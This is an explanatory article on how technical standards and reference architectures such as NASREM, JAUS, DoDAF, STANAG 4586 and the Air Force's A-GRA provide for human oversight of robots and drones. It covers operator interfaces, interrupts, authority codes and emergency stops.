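# How reference architectures and technical standards specify human oversight of autonomous systems

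## What are reference architectures and standards, and how can they contain assumptions about human oversight?

A technical standard is a published set of rules that lets different makers build products that work together or reach the same level of safety. A reference architecture is a reusable template for a class of systems. It names the components, how they relate, and their interfaces, which are the defined messages or signals through which components communicate. Engineers use both to build autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that carry out tasks with some freedom from step-by-step human command, such as warehouse robots, driverless vehicles and software agents. Human oversight is a person's ability to monitor such a system and to approve, interrupt, correct or stop what it does. A standard or reference architecture can determine much about oversight without discussing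 it directly, because the components and messages it lists may or may not include a role for a person.

### From reference model to working system

The most abstract of these documents is the reference model, which lists the functions and concepts common to a class of systems without prescribing a design. The *Reference Model for Service Oriented Architecture 1.0* (2006), from the software vendor and user consortium OASIS, uses houses to explain how a reference model differs from more concrete documents. Every house needs somewhere to eat, so "eating area" belongs in the reference model. A kitchen is one way to provide an eating area, so it belongs in a reference architecture. The blueprint of a particular house adds the windows and building materials. A single reference model can support several architectures. In dense housing, for example, many families might share a communal kitchen, and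 a space station would need a different architecture.

*A Reference Model for Agent-Based Command and Control Systems*, a 2006 paper by Dugan, Modi and colleagues from Drexel University and a US Army research centre, describes a chain from reference model to reference architecture to design to implementation. Each step can lead to several versions of the next. In 2010, *A Methodology for Developing an Agent Systems Reference Architecture*, by Nguyen, Usbeck and colleagues, developed a reference architecture from that model by analysing three toolkits for building software agents. The model lists mobility, the movement of an agent from one host program to another, as a function. Two of the toolkits pause the agent, package it and send it across, while the third keeps a shared copy synchronised on both sides. The architecture records both patterns, and a designer then picks one.

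The US Department of Defense's *Reference Architecture Description* (2010), issued by its chief information officer, defines a reference architecture as an authoritative source that "guides and constrains" later architectures and solutions. Such an architecture has five elements: a strategic purpose, principles, technical positions (the standards to follow), patterns and a vocabulary. Some clauses constrain more tightly than others. One principle quoted in the document requires all users to hold a portable identity credential, while another lets each military department decide how many separate user directories to run. A reference architecture for robots could likewise require an operator's console or leave that decision to those who build the system.

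Reference architectures and standards come from several kinds of organizations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish formal international standards, which committees of experts draft and approve by consensus. Consortia such as OASIS, internet engineers, defence ministries, universities and single companies write the rest. Their aims differ, and a drafter trying to make two vendors' products exchange messages may never need to consider where the person is in the system.

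### Requirements, recommendations and conformance

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the capitalized words that internet specifications use to show how binding a statement is. MUST marks an absolute requirement and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an engineer may set aside for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional. The ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021) use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. They use "must" only for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature or the rules of a particular country.

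A product conforms to a standard if it meets the mandatory requirements. It can conform without meeting any provision that uses "should", so the verb in a clause about people determines whether that clause is mandatory.

Drafting rules also limit which requirements about people a committee can write. ISO/IEC allow only objectively verifiable requirements and ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A clause demanding "adequate supervision" fails that rule. A committee can require a robot to halt within one second of a signal, but it is much harder to write a test for whether the person holding the button understands what is going on.

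ISO/IEC also ask drafters to express requirements in terms of performance wherever possible. In their example of a table, "four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while a performance requirement would set the stability and strength the table must show under test. For robots, this preference can favor requirements that do not call for a human operator. "The robot shall stop before it reaches a person" is a performance requirement that a sensor can satisfy as well as a guard with a button can, whereas "The robot shall have an operator station" is a design requirement, which ISO/IEC discourage. They do warn drafters not to lose important features when converting design requirements into performance requirements.

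Bradner similarly urges writers to use MUST only where products need it to work together or where it limits behaviour that could cause harm. Programs can exchange messages with nobody watching, so the case for requiring a human role in an internet specification would usually have to rest on the risk of harm.

### When a voluntary standard becomes binding

ISO/IEC state that a standard imposes no obligation by itself, though a law or contract that refers to it can. For example, if a warehouse owner writes a robot standard into a purchase contract, the seller must meet its "shall" clauses. Governments can also create obligations by copying or citing a standard in a regulation, and sometimes they treat a maker who follows the standard as complying with the law.

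Internal policy is a weaker way to secure conformity. The Department of Defense expects its component organisations to conform "to the maximum extent possible" to *The DoDAF Architecture Framework Version 2.02* (2010), its common method for describing architectures. Recommendations can also acquire some force. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in the newsletter of KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, warn that judges and contract partners may decide that a maker knew of non-mandatory content and had to observe it. They advise committees to decide whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving it out.

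### What counts as oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) complain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard without specifying what it should consist of. In their working definition, one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law require it. Oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns people to it and trains them. To intervene, they need both the understanding to recognise that something needs doing and the control to do it.

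Gaube and colleagues distinguish doing a task from overseeing it. In their hospital example, an emergency clinician does the task by reading a brain scan with the help of an AI tool, and a senior radiologist oversees it by auditing the resulting diagnoses. The presence of people in a system therefore doesn't show that people oversee it. For example, a worker who takes goods off a robot's shelves all day may be unable to see or change the robot's plans.

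Engineers and officials often describe a person's position relative to "the loop", meaning the decision process. A human in the loop takes a direct part, typically by giving or approving the command. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can override it. When humans are out of (or off) the loop, nobody takes part.

These labels are inexact. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues for abandoning them in defence policy and uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, which includes steering and switching the system on and off, the driver is in the loop. If the process is only managing speed and distance, the same driver, doing the same things, is on the loop. DiNapoli also objects that the terminology sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement.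 The terms are still used as shorthand, but two documents that both specify a human in the loop may describe quite different arrangements, so comparing them requires reading particular clauses.

### Three places where an assumption can sit

Take an invented standard for warehouse robots, wheeled machines that carry shelving under the direction of a fleet-control program.

Its list of components might include an operator station, a desk with a screen and controls. Every conforming warehouse then has somewhere for a person to work, and somebody has to decide what the screen shows. If the list contains only robots, charging docks and the fleet-control program, a builder can conform without providing for a person anywhere. (A station does not guarantee that anyone sits at it.)

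The interface matters just as much for human oversight. Suppose the robots accept four messages: MOVE, LIFT, LOWER and STOP. The STOP message lets someone interrupt a robot but not refuse an action beforehand. That would require an approval step, in which the robot announces what it is about to do and waits for an answer. If STOP carries no information about its sender, neither the robot nor an investigator reading the logs after an accident can tell whether it came from the shift supervisor or the fleet-control program. The robot also can't give the supervisor priority, so the program could send MOVE a moment later and the robot would set off again.

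A standard's assurance rules can also contain assumptions about human oversight, even if they aren't in a section labelled "human". An assurance level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test a function, according to the harm its failure could cause. Suppose the standard puts collision avoidance in the strictest grade but accepts a lower one where a trained attendant watches the aisle with a stop button. The rule doesn't require an attendant, but it gives the builder a reason to hire one, since the builder then saves on testing. It also assumes that the attendant will notice a fault and react in time. If that assumption is wrong, the warehouse has less-tested software and an attendant who can't compensate for its faults.

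### Four ways to treat the human role

The four labels below, which do not come from any standards body, make it easier to compare such clauses across very different documents. A human role is *required* if the document mandates it, *recommended* if the document advises it, *interchangeable* if the document allows either a person or a machine to fill it, and *unspecified* if the document does not mention it. The table applies these labels to stopping the warehouse robots.

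| Label | Invented clause | What a conforming warehouse may do |
|---|---|---|
| Required | "A trained person shall supervise the robots whenever they move, and shall be able to send STOP." | Run only with a person on duty |
| Recommended | "A trained person should supervise the robots whenever they move." | Run unattended, if the owner has a good reason |
| Interchangeable | "Robots shall obey STOP from any authorised controller." | Give the job to a person or to a program |
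| Unspecified | No clause on stopping or supervision | Whatever the builder decides |

The interchangeable clause, which allows either a person or a program to give a command, is the easiest to misread. A STOP command looks like a provision for human control, and an inspector can confirm that it works, but the warehouse may run all night with a program as the only possible sender. In the Agent Systems Reference Model that Dugan and colleagues describe, for example, an agent's orders "could come from human operators, or from other agents".

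If a standard defines a STOP message but doesn't specify the sender, the clause counts as interchangeable, because anything able to send the message can fill the role. A clause that reduces the required testing when an attendant is present comes closest to recommended, since the builder can leave out the attendant but must then do more testing. If an automatic monitor qualified for the same reduction, the role would be interchangeable. The labels apply to clauses rather than whole documents, because one standard could require an operator station and still accept STOP from anything on the network.

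### Leaving oversight out is different from forbidding it

Bradner's vocabulary expresses a prohibition as MUST NOT, and ISO/IEC's as "shall not". A negative recommendation, by ISO/IEC's definition, marks a choice as not preferred without prohibiting it. If the warehouse standard contains nothing about stopping, the builder is still free to fit a stop button to every robot, install a console and hire attendants. To show that a standard excludes people, a critic would have to find a clause that rules them out or a requirement that no person could meet, such as a limit of ten milliseconds for approving each move.

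Builders have the most freedom when one company makes everything. In a mixed fleet, a maker can add a private STOP message, but other makers' robots will not recognise it. Making STOP optional in the standard only partly solves this. Under Bradner's definition of MAY, products with and without an optional feature must still work together, except for the feature itself. A console with a stop button and a robot that lacks the option would exchange every message correctly except STOP. Once many warehouses have bought equipment built around the original message set, adding the missing command means updating or replacing all of it. An early omission can then persist simply because switching is expensive, which economists call lock-in.

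## What place did early robot control architectures give the human operator?

US government engineers wrote NASREM in the 1980s for a space robot, and the US military began JAUS in 1998 for its unmanned vehicles. Both architectures let a human operator or a program send the same commands to a machine. NASREM describes the operator's part in detail, down to the joystick and the light pen, while JAUS defines a commander without specifying whether it is a person.

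### NASREM's six levels

NASA's plans for a space station included the Flight Telerobotic Servicer, a robot for repairing and refuelling satellites. A telerobot is a robot that a person can operate from a distance, though this one was also meant to work by itself. *NASA/NBS Standard Reference Model for Telerobot Control System Architecture (NASREM)* (Albus, McCain and Lumia, 1989) laid out its control system as a guideline for its builders. The National Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, published the first edition in 1987.

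NASREM divides control into six levels. Each level receives a task from the level above, breaks it into smaller tasks and passes those down, until the lowest level sends voltages to the motors. Albus and colleagues compare this with the chains of command in armies and businesses. As in an army, each module receives commands from only one supervisor at a time.

The architecture also has three columns of modules. Task decomposition modules plan and issue commands. World modelling modules maintain the system's best estimate of its surroundings and predict what an action would do. Sensory processing modules compare those predictions with what the sensors pick up. All three exchange data through a shared database called the global memory.

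Every level of the hierarchy has an operator interface, so a person can intervene at whichever level the job requires. The table shows the kind of command an operator can send to each level in place of the one the level above would send.

| Level | What it does | How far ahead it plans | What an operator can send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Operations control | Schedules work on all the satellites awaiting service | Over an hour | New priorities, added or deleted jobs, schedule changes |
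| 5. Service bay | Splits the servicing of a satellite into tasks on single objects | Over 10 minutes | Assignments of robots to bays, changes to task sequences |
| 4. Object/task | Turns a task on an object into a series of movements | About 30 seconds | An object and a task, such as removing a module |
| 3. Elemental move | Finds a path that avoids obstacles | About 2 seconds | Key poses, or movements such as approaching a grip point |
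| 2. Primitive | Computes smooth, efficient motion along the path | 0.3 seconds | A safe path |
| 1. Servo | Drives the joints | 0.015 seconds | Joystick commands for motion and force |

An operator can also intervene halfway through level 1 and drive the joints directly, either one by one or with a replica arm whose movements the robot copies.

Entering commands at a lower level gives the operator finer control but also makes the operator responsible for more. Level 2, for example, assumes that any path it receives is free of collisions, because level 3 normally checks for them. An operator who draws a path for level 2 must therefore do that check, probably without level 3's geometric model of every nearby edge and surface.

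The planning times also limit which plans a person can review. A plan that covers 15 milliseconds is too short, but a level 4 plan covers roughly seven movements and half a minute, which gives a person time to look at it and object. NASREM partly supports this. Its interface can simulate a planned move before the robot makes it, and an operator can change a later part of a plan before the robot gets there. But the architecture has no approval step, so the robot does not have to wait for anyone to look at the simulation. Albus and colleagues don't mention adding one, though a builder could do so fairly easily, since level 4 plans can carry a flag that delays a movement until some condition holds, and that condition could be a person's consent.

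### What the operator can see

Much of NASREM's operator interface is for monitoring the robot. Operators can call up maps, the robot's list of recognised objects, the confidence levels of its estimates, its past actions and its plans. They may also have live video overlaid with graphics, which lets them compare the robot's estimate of an object's position with the actual position.

Operators can also correct the robot's perception. If the vision system fails to match an object to its stored model, they can point out the matching edges with a light pen or use a joystick to line up a wireframe drawing with the picture. Once the two nearly coincide, the software completes the match and then tracks the object.

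Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs understanding and control, and NASREM offered unusually rich means for both, including these displays. But an operator might not have been able to use them all, because six levels of maps, graphs and state variables are a lot to watch. NASREM also does not specify how many operators there should be or which displays they need in an emergency.

In NASREM, a person can also work within the system without overseeing it. At level 5, an automated service bay manager divides the work among whatever is in the bay. In one example, the bay contains two telerobots, an astronaut, a berthing fixture and a store of parts, each with its own task scheduler. The astronaut receives task commands from the same level as the robots do, so unless someone also sits at an operator interface, the machine is directing the astronaut.

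### Interrupting, sharing and handing back control

Albus and colleagues say that an operator can step in at any time, but add that interrupts take effect only at "frequent points in time" that fit the system's processing cycle. This limit keeps all the modules working from the same data. In one implementation they describe, a clock ticks every millisecond. At each tick, the communication system moves finished results into global memory, which then stays unchanged while the modules compute. If an operator's command arrived during a computation, some modules might act on the old command and others on the new one.

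NASREM allows two kinds of synchronisation point and leaves the choice to the builder. If interrupts wait for the next clock tick, the delay is a millisecond. If they wait for the current subtask to end, the delay depends on the level. Level 4 issues a new movement about once a second, but level 5 issues a new task only about every ten seconds, so an operator who wants to change the work of a service bay could wait ten seconds or more.

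The operator and the robot can also share control to varying degrees. The operator can take over completely from some level downward, which disables the levels above, or load a program and leave the robot to run it. Between these extremes, the operator might aim a camera while the robot moves it through space. The system can also blend two commands for the same motion by giving each a percentage weight and adding them.

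Suppose the operator's command has a weight of 75% and the program's has 25%. The operator moves the joystick to command 10 centimetres per second, while the program commands 2. The arm moves at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 centimetres per second. If the operator then lets the joystick spring back to zero, the arm keeps moving at 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 centimetres per second, because the program's command still applies. Anyone using a blended mode therefore needs a separate way to stop the robot, and NASREM includes stopping it among the operator's actions.

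When returning control, the operator can have the robot resume from wherever the operator left it or restart from the point where the operator interrupted it. The interface processor, which sits between the operator's controls and the robot's modules, handles the synchronisation in both cases.

### A safety system that also limits the operator

NASREM recommends a separate safety system that stays on in every mode, including when a person has full control. It keeps the robot out of forbidden regions. Some of these are physical, such as the space around a fragile antenna, and others are combinations of conditions, such as moving too fast with a heavy load. The safety system has its own world model and redundant sensors, and it and the control system test each other from time to time.

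Albus and colleagues list operator error, along with failed sensors and controls, among the problems the safety system should guard against. The safety system can therefore override the operator, even though the operator can override the robot's plans. They expect that the safety system may need to be at least as sophisticated as the control system.

If NASREM's safety system is wrong, for example because a faulty sensor wrongly shows the arm inside a forbidden region, it could block an operator who is trying to prevent damage. NASREM calls for error messages and "appropriate action" when either system detects a fault in the other, but it does not specify who receives the messages or whether a person may switch the safety system off.

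### A takeover at the object/task level

Suppose level 5 has sent a telerobot the command to replace a faulty electronics module on a satellite. Level 4 divides the job among the robot's arms, cameras, stabiliser and transport system, and plans the next several movements. The right arm starts moving towards the module.

An operator watching the television picture notices a loose flap of insulation over the grip point. The robot's model doesn't include the flap. The operator decides to have the robot cut the flap away first and enters at level 4 by marking the insulation on the screen and choosing a cutting task.

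The interface processor converts this into level 4's input format, checks it and holds it until the next synchronisation point. If the builder tied interrupts to the ends of subtasks, the arm first finishes its current movement, which takes about a second. The processor then writes the cutting command to the place in global memory where level 4 reads its commands, so level 5 no longer directs this robot.

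Once the operator has decided what to do, the robot works out how and carries out most of the task. Level 4 plans the cutting movements, level 3 finds a clear path, level 2 smooths the motion and level 1 drives the joints. The safety system stays on throughout.

Once the flap is gone, the operator hands back control. Restarting from the point of interruption works well here because the robot still has to reach and grip the module. It would work less well if the operator had also removed the module by hand. The old plan would then send the arm to grip a missing module, unless the sensors had already updated the world model and prompted a new plan. Meanwhile, the job is running late, and level 5 revises its plans about once a minute, so other robots in the bay may briefly work to outdated timings.

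Level 4 handled the operator's command just as it would have handled one from level 5, so the source of the command was interchangeable, in the sense used earlier for the warehouse robots. Albus and colleagues present this as a convenience of global memory, since the modules that read a command "need not know whether" it came from a human operator or from the next level up.

This design lets one set of modules serve both remote operation and autonomous work, so engineers build and test it once. If an upper level fails, a person can stand in for it without any change to the levels below. But as with a warehouse STOP message that doesn't identify its sender, the receiving module can't give a person priority over a program. NASREM's interface processor handles whatever the operator enters, so a builder could have it log which commands came from a person, but the levels that carry out the commands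 don't use that information.

### How NIST's wider work treated the operator

NASREM was one version of the Real-time Control System (RCS), a longer-running NIST design. NIST first built RCS for laboratory robots and adapted it for an experimental factory in the early 1980s, according to *An Overview of NASREM* (Albus, Quintero and Lumia, 1994). It went into undersea vehicles and Army robots from 1986, and NASREM followed in 1987. NIST later extended RCS to unmanned military vehicles under the name 4D/RCS.

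The 1994 overview keeps the operator interface but describes it more loosely. It says each level "may provide" an interface where a person can take control, rather than "provides" one as in 1989, and that the operator can enter at a time of his choosing "if so designed". A list of ten working rules for RCS designers includes allowing a human interface at any node, meaning any group of control modules in the hierarchy.

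This small change matters to a builder who reads the text closely, because "may" only permits, so a builder could leave out some of the interfaces and still follow the 1994 description. The same overview still counts people among the parts of a control system and states that practical intelligent machines "almost always require some level of human interaction", so the change shouldn't be read as a loss of interest in operators. The wording may have changed because the 1994 text describes a general architecture, while the 1989 text specified a particular robot with a crew nearby.

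### JAUS and its commanders

JAUS, the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, began in a Pentagon robotics programme. According to *The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, A Set of SAE Interoperability Standards*, its aims were to buy fewer "stove-pipe" systems, which work only with their own parts, and to shorten development by reusing components. *The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems Reference Architecture Specification* (2007), version 3.3, describes four main layers:

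- A system is the whole group, such as two robotic bulldozers, a radio repeater and the unit that an operator uses to control them.
- A subsystem is one distinct unit within the group, such as a single bulldozer or the operator control unit.
- A node is a computing capability within a subsystem, such as the bulldozer's vision processor.
- A component is a piece of software with one function, such as steering towards a list of map coordinates.

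JAUS lets the engineer decide how to arrange these parts. Its only absolute requirement is that messages between JAUS components follow the JAUS format. It gives an operator control unit as an example of a subsystem, but a developer can build a conforming system without one.

Two components give the orders. The System Commander coordinates everything in the system, and the Subsystem Commander does the same for one vehicle, including its mission planning. Both can send any message to any component. The specification treats humans and computers as interchangeable in both roles, stating that the functions "may be performed by humans or by computer resources, or both".

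When a person is in command, the screen and controls count as part of the commander component. Everything else in the vehicle communicates with that component through messages and has no information about who or what is operating it. The specification's diagrams often show a person in this role. In several, an operator acting as System Commander sets a vehicle's route and speed, but these are examples, and a planning program could send the same route.

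As in NASREM, a machine can alter the commander's orders. An optional component called the Reflexive Driver sits just above the one that moves the vehicle. It normally passes commands through unchanged, but if a command would cause a collision or a rollover, it substitutes a safer one, whether the command came from a person or a program.

### Authority codes

JAUS lets both people and programs command a vehicle, so it needs a way to settle conflicts between them. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, took over the architecture and turned it into a family of standards. One of these, *AS5710 JAUS Core Service Set*, includes an Access Control service, which gives one component at a time exclusive control for safety-critical operations.

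The service ranks components by a code from 0 to 255, with 255 the highest, according to OpenJAUS's *SetAuthority* (2019), part of an online reference generated from the SAE service definitions. Each controllable service starts with a default code, the minimum a component needs to take control. When a component takes control, the service adopts that component's code, and another component then needs a higher code to displace it. The rules below come from the state table in OpenJAUS's *AccessControl*, but the numbers in them are invented.

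An operator station and a planning program might both request control of a vehicle whose driving service has a default code of 50. If the planner requests control first, it gets it because its code is above 50.

| Event | Operator 200, planner 100 | Operator 100, planner 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator requests control | Accepted, and the planner is told it has lost control | Refused for insufficient authority |
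| Operator sends a new route | The vehicle follows it | The vehicle ignores it |
| Planner sends a new route | The vehicle ignores it | The vehicle follows it |
| Operator's radio link fails | Control lapses after the time-out, and the planner can take it again | No effect on who is driving |

If the codes are equal, whichever already has control keeps it, so an operator and a planner both at 150 could not displace each other.

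Under the time-out, a controlling component loses control if it does not repeat its request within a set number of seconds. This stops a dead radio from locking everyone else out of the vehicle. But if the operator's code is 200 and the planner's is 100, the planner can also resume driving after a few seconds of lost contact without anyone having decided that it should. According to OpenJAUS's *ReportTimeout*, a setting of zero turns the time-out off. A silent operator then keeps control until a component with a higher code takes it. A builder has to decide which behavior is less dangerous for the vehicle. It may be better to leave a bulldozer waiting on an empty site, while an aircraft with a broken link needs something to fly it.

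A high code does not guarantee control, either. Under OpenJAUS's *ConfirmControl* (2019), a component can return "not available" if it doesn't support interruption or is doing something that prevents a handover.

A later extension, OpenJAUS's *EnhancedAccessControl*, lets a component ask the current controller to hand over control, even if the component has a lower rank. The controller can accept, refuse or tell it to wait. If the planning program has control, it decides whether a lower-ranked human operator can take over the vehicle.

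The authority code does not indicate whether a person is in control. It is a single byte, and no part of its range is reserved for human operators. A component can ask a service who controls it, but the reply, defined in OpenJAUS's *ReportControl*, contains only the controller's address and authority code. An investigator with a record of which address belonged to which console could often work out whether the controller was a person, except where the commander is "both", because a person and a program then share one component and one address.

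All operators of Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station, have equal rank. Only one has control at a time, but NASA's *Access Control* lets any operator take over at any time. The new operator requests control, receives a token and uses it to claim the robot. This simple arrangement lets people intervene but relies on them not to take the robot from one another by mistake. It would be harder to justify for an armed vehicle or one with dozens of possible controllers.

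### Stopping without taking control

An operator with a code of 100 can't steer a vehicle while a planner with a code of 200 controls it, but may still be able to stop it. In the state table of OpenJAUS's *Management*, the commands to pause, resume, reset or shut down a component work only if they come from its current controller, but the Set Emergency command has no such condition. The only emergency code in OpenJAUS's *SetEmergency* is STOP. According to ACTIVE-IST's *JAUS::SetEmergency Class Reference*, documentation for a JAUS software library, a component that receives the command must enter its emergency state.

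The component also keeps a list of the senders that declared the emergency, and only a sender on that list can clear it. A higher code alone therefore doesn't let the planner cancel the operator's stop.

Separating the power to stop a vehicle from the power to direct it gives people significant protection, because even components with little authority can stop the vehicle. But the operator is interchangeable in this role too, since a collision monitor or another vehicle's planner can send the same stop command.

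### Why the designers left the commander open

The 2007 specification doesn't explain its wording about commanders, but its general design principles suggest some reasons. One is that vehicles would become more autonomous. JAUS was to cover every kind of unmanned system "from remote control toward autonomous", and a single vehicle had to be able to gain autonomy during its working life. Because the System Commander need not be a person, the Army could replace the operator of a remote-controlled bulldozer with a planning program and stay within the architecture, leaving the other components unchanged.

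Another principle is technology independence. The specification warns that an architecture built around one technical solution may exclude a better one. For example, a vehicle might detect obstacles with a camera or a laser, so the architecture should not require either. By the same reasoning, an operator and a planning program are two ways to perform the function of command.

Better routes alone may not justify replacing an operator with a planner. Engineers can compare their routes by counting the obstacles each one misses, as they would compare a camera with a laser, but an army may also want a person in command because someone has to answer for what the vehicle does. JAUS was an attempt to make parts work together and cut costs, though, and it could reasonably have left the question of who should command to the people who buy and use the vehicles, since a general architecture for bulldozers,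 aircraft and seabed sensors is a poor place to settle it.

JAUS could have let either a person or a program act as commander and still added a field to its control messages identifying which one was in charge. This field would have let a vehicle give a person priority, or let an inspector check whether a person was there. It would have been crude for mixed teams of operators and software, and a careless builder could have set it wrongly. Builders can partly make up for its absence with their own convention, such as reserving codes above 200 for human operators, but other vendors are not required to follow it.

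NASREM had treated the source of a command as irrelevant to the receiving module almost twenty years earlier. The 2007 JAUS specification lists only two applicable documents, a set of military computing standards and a guide to metric units, so the list gives no evidence that JAUS took the design from NASREM. Two groups of engineers who wanted the same modules to serve both operators and programs could easily have arrived at it separately.

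## How do defence frameworks and weapons rules specify human control?

NASREM and JAUS let a builder give command of a machine to a person or to a program. If armed forces decide which should have command, they do so in other documents. Architecture frameworks specify the diagrams engineers draw to describe a system. Interface standards define the messages between a drone and its control station. Policy directives impose duties on the people who design, approve and use weapons. The strongest US statement on human control of autonomous weapons is in a policy directive, and the public interface documents contain little that corresponds to it.

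### Diagrams of a system and the people in it

The Department of Defense's architecture framework, DoDAF, gives architects a common set of diagrams and tables so that officials can compare designs across programmes. Version 2.02 has 52 of these, grouped into eight viewpoints. An architect describing an armed drone might draw the organisations involved and who commands whom, the activities in a mission, the order of messages between participants, and the data links that carry those messages.

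People can appear in many of these diagrams. The organisation chart includes roles such as drone pilot or strike commander, and an activity diagram can show which role approves a strike. But DoDAF uses the term "performer" for whatever carries out an activity, whether a person, a machine or a combination of them. As with the warehouse robots' STOP message, an architect could therefore assign the approval to either a colonel or a targeting program and still follow the framework. Architects also choose which diagrams to produce based on the decision being made, so a set about radio bandwidth may not show any people.

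This flexibility suits DoDAF because its purpose is to describe systems. If it had no way to represent a weapon that selects its own targets, officials reviewing the drawings could miss such a weapon.

NATO's framework has the same purpose, and its 2007 version included a similar organisation chart. Researchers working with NATO's human factors panel still thought that such frameworks described equipment far better than the people who would run it. *Architecture Framework Human View* (Handley and Smillie, 2008) presented their solution, an extra viewpoint with eight products, meant to involve specialists in staffing, training and workload while engineers could still change the design.

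| Human View product | What it records |
|---|---|
| Concept | How people fit into the operation as a whole |
| Constraints | Limits such as staff numbers, health hazards and human abilities |
| Tasks | What people do, and how work divides between people and machines |
| Roles | The responsibilities, authority and skills of each job |
| Human network | Who communicates with whom, and how teams form |
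| Training | The instruction each role needs |
| Metrics | Measures of human performance, such as response time |
| Human dynamics | How all of these change during operations |

Suppose one supervisor has to approve every target that four drones propose, and each check takes 20 seconds. If each drone proposes a target once a minute, the supervisor has 4 × 20 = 80 seconds of checking to do every minute. An architect would discover this overload in the human dynamics product, but not in a message diagram, which would show only that every request for approval has a recipient.

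The later Unified Architecture Framework also has a viewpoint for personnel. It generalises DoDAF's principles, according to SPEC Innovations, a maker of engineering software. But even a complete set of Human View diagrams only records a decision that a person should approve something. Making the aircraft wait for that approval requires a message that both the aircraft and the control station recognise.

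### NATO's standard for drone control stations

STANAG 4586 is a NATO agreement on the interfaces of drone control stations, which member nations can adopt in whole or in part. Most drones at the time had their own data links and message formats, so one country's station generally couldn't control another country's aircraft. Edition 3 of NATO's standard divides the control system into standard parts:

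- The core control system is the station software with which an operator plans and runs a mission.
- The vehicle-specific module translates between standard messages and the formats of a particular aircraft. The aircraft's manufacturer generally supplies it, and it can run on the ground or on board.
- The data link interface defines the messages between the core system and the module.
- The command and control interface connects the station to military headquarters and their information systems.
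- The human-computer interface sets out what the station must display and what the operator must be able to enter.

When an operator orders a drone to climb, the core system produces a standard message and the vehicle-specific module converts it into whatever the autopilot accepts. The drone's reply takes the same route back. A station can therefore control a new type of aircraft once it has the right module. An aircraft that handles the standard messages and data link doesn't need a module.

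The standard requires a human-computer interface. The core system "shall provide a user interface" through which a qualified operator can conduct every phase of a mission. Stations don't need identical screens, and the standard leaves the number of displays and switches to the designer. It separates alerts into warnings, which call for immediate action; cautions, which call for immediate awareness; and advisories, which call for neither. JAUS, by contrast, mentioned an operator control unit only as an example of what a system might contain.

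The standard doesn't, however, set operators' proficiency levels. NATO acknowledges that a minimum level is also necessary but places it outside the agreement's scope. The standard is also deliberately worded to avoid implying any particular national concept of operations, so each nation decides how many drones an operator controls and who has the authority to fire.

Under STANAG 4586, the operator exercises some control before take-off. Drones need to recover automatically if the data link fails, and the operator chooses how while planning the mission, for example by setting a recovery route. The drone may act on that choice hours later. In JAUS, by contrast, a planning program could resume driving after a time-out without anyone having chosen that outcome.

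### Levels of interoperability

The standard's five levels of interoperability describe what a station can do with a drone.

| Level | What the station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive or pass on the drone's sensor data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as a camera or weapon |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
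| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

These levels describe what a control station can do with an aircraft, so they differ from levels of autonomy, a kind of scale that the Pentagon's Defense Science Board criticised in 2012. A soldier might steer a small drone by hand, while a large drone plans its own route and needs permission only to change it. Both stations could be at level 4, because each can control its aircraft in flight. If an allied unit can only receive video directly from the large drone, that unit's station is at level 2, although the drone is as autonomous as before.

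Edition 3 defines the levels independently, so one station can control the camera at level 3 while another flies the aircraft at level 4. A nation can also restrict levels 3 to 5 to monitoring only or control only. An officer with monitor-only access at level 4 can follow the whole flight but can't intervene. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this access gives an overseer information that may support understanding, but no control.

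The levels help an investigator work out which stations could command the aircraft or its weapon, but not how much the aircraft decided for itself or whether a person at the station reviewed those decisions. A builder would need to check the current requirements in the newer edition, NATO's *STANAG 4586* (2017).

### The Air Force's architecture for uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) separates the software that conducts the mission from the aircraft that carries it. *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of slides from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center unit that manages these programmes, names flight autonomy and mission autonomy as the two main parts. The aircraft's manufacturer builds the flight autonomy, which performs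 the primary flight functions. Another company can supply the mission autonomy, which handles tactics and the mission as a whole, and the manufacturer then integrates it into the aircraft. A diagram in the slides also includes boxes for command and control (C2) and the vehicle management system (VMS) but doesn't explain either.

The split is partly commercial, because the Air Force wants to buy aircraft and mission software separately and avoid dependence on one vendor. It also serves safety, since engineers can change the mission software without affecting airworthiness, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the overview on the Air Force's standards portal, advertises swaps between aircraft "in hours rather than months".

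Several companies joined the work during 2025. In July, the flight automation company Reliable Robotics signed a research agreement with the Air Force to collaborate on A-GRA (AIN, 2025). Merlin Labs works on contingency management, which covers detecting faults, recovering from failures and adapting to mission changes. FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* lists a lighter operator workload among the expected benefits. The design of contingency software is important for oversight because the software may handle problems that would otherwise go to a person.

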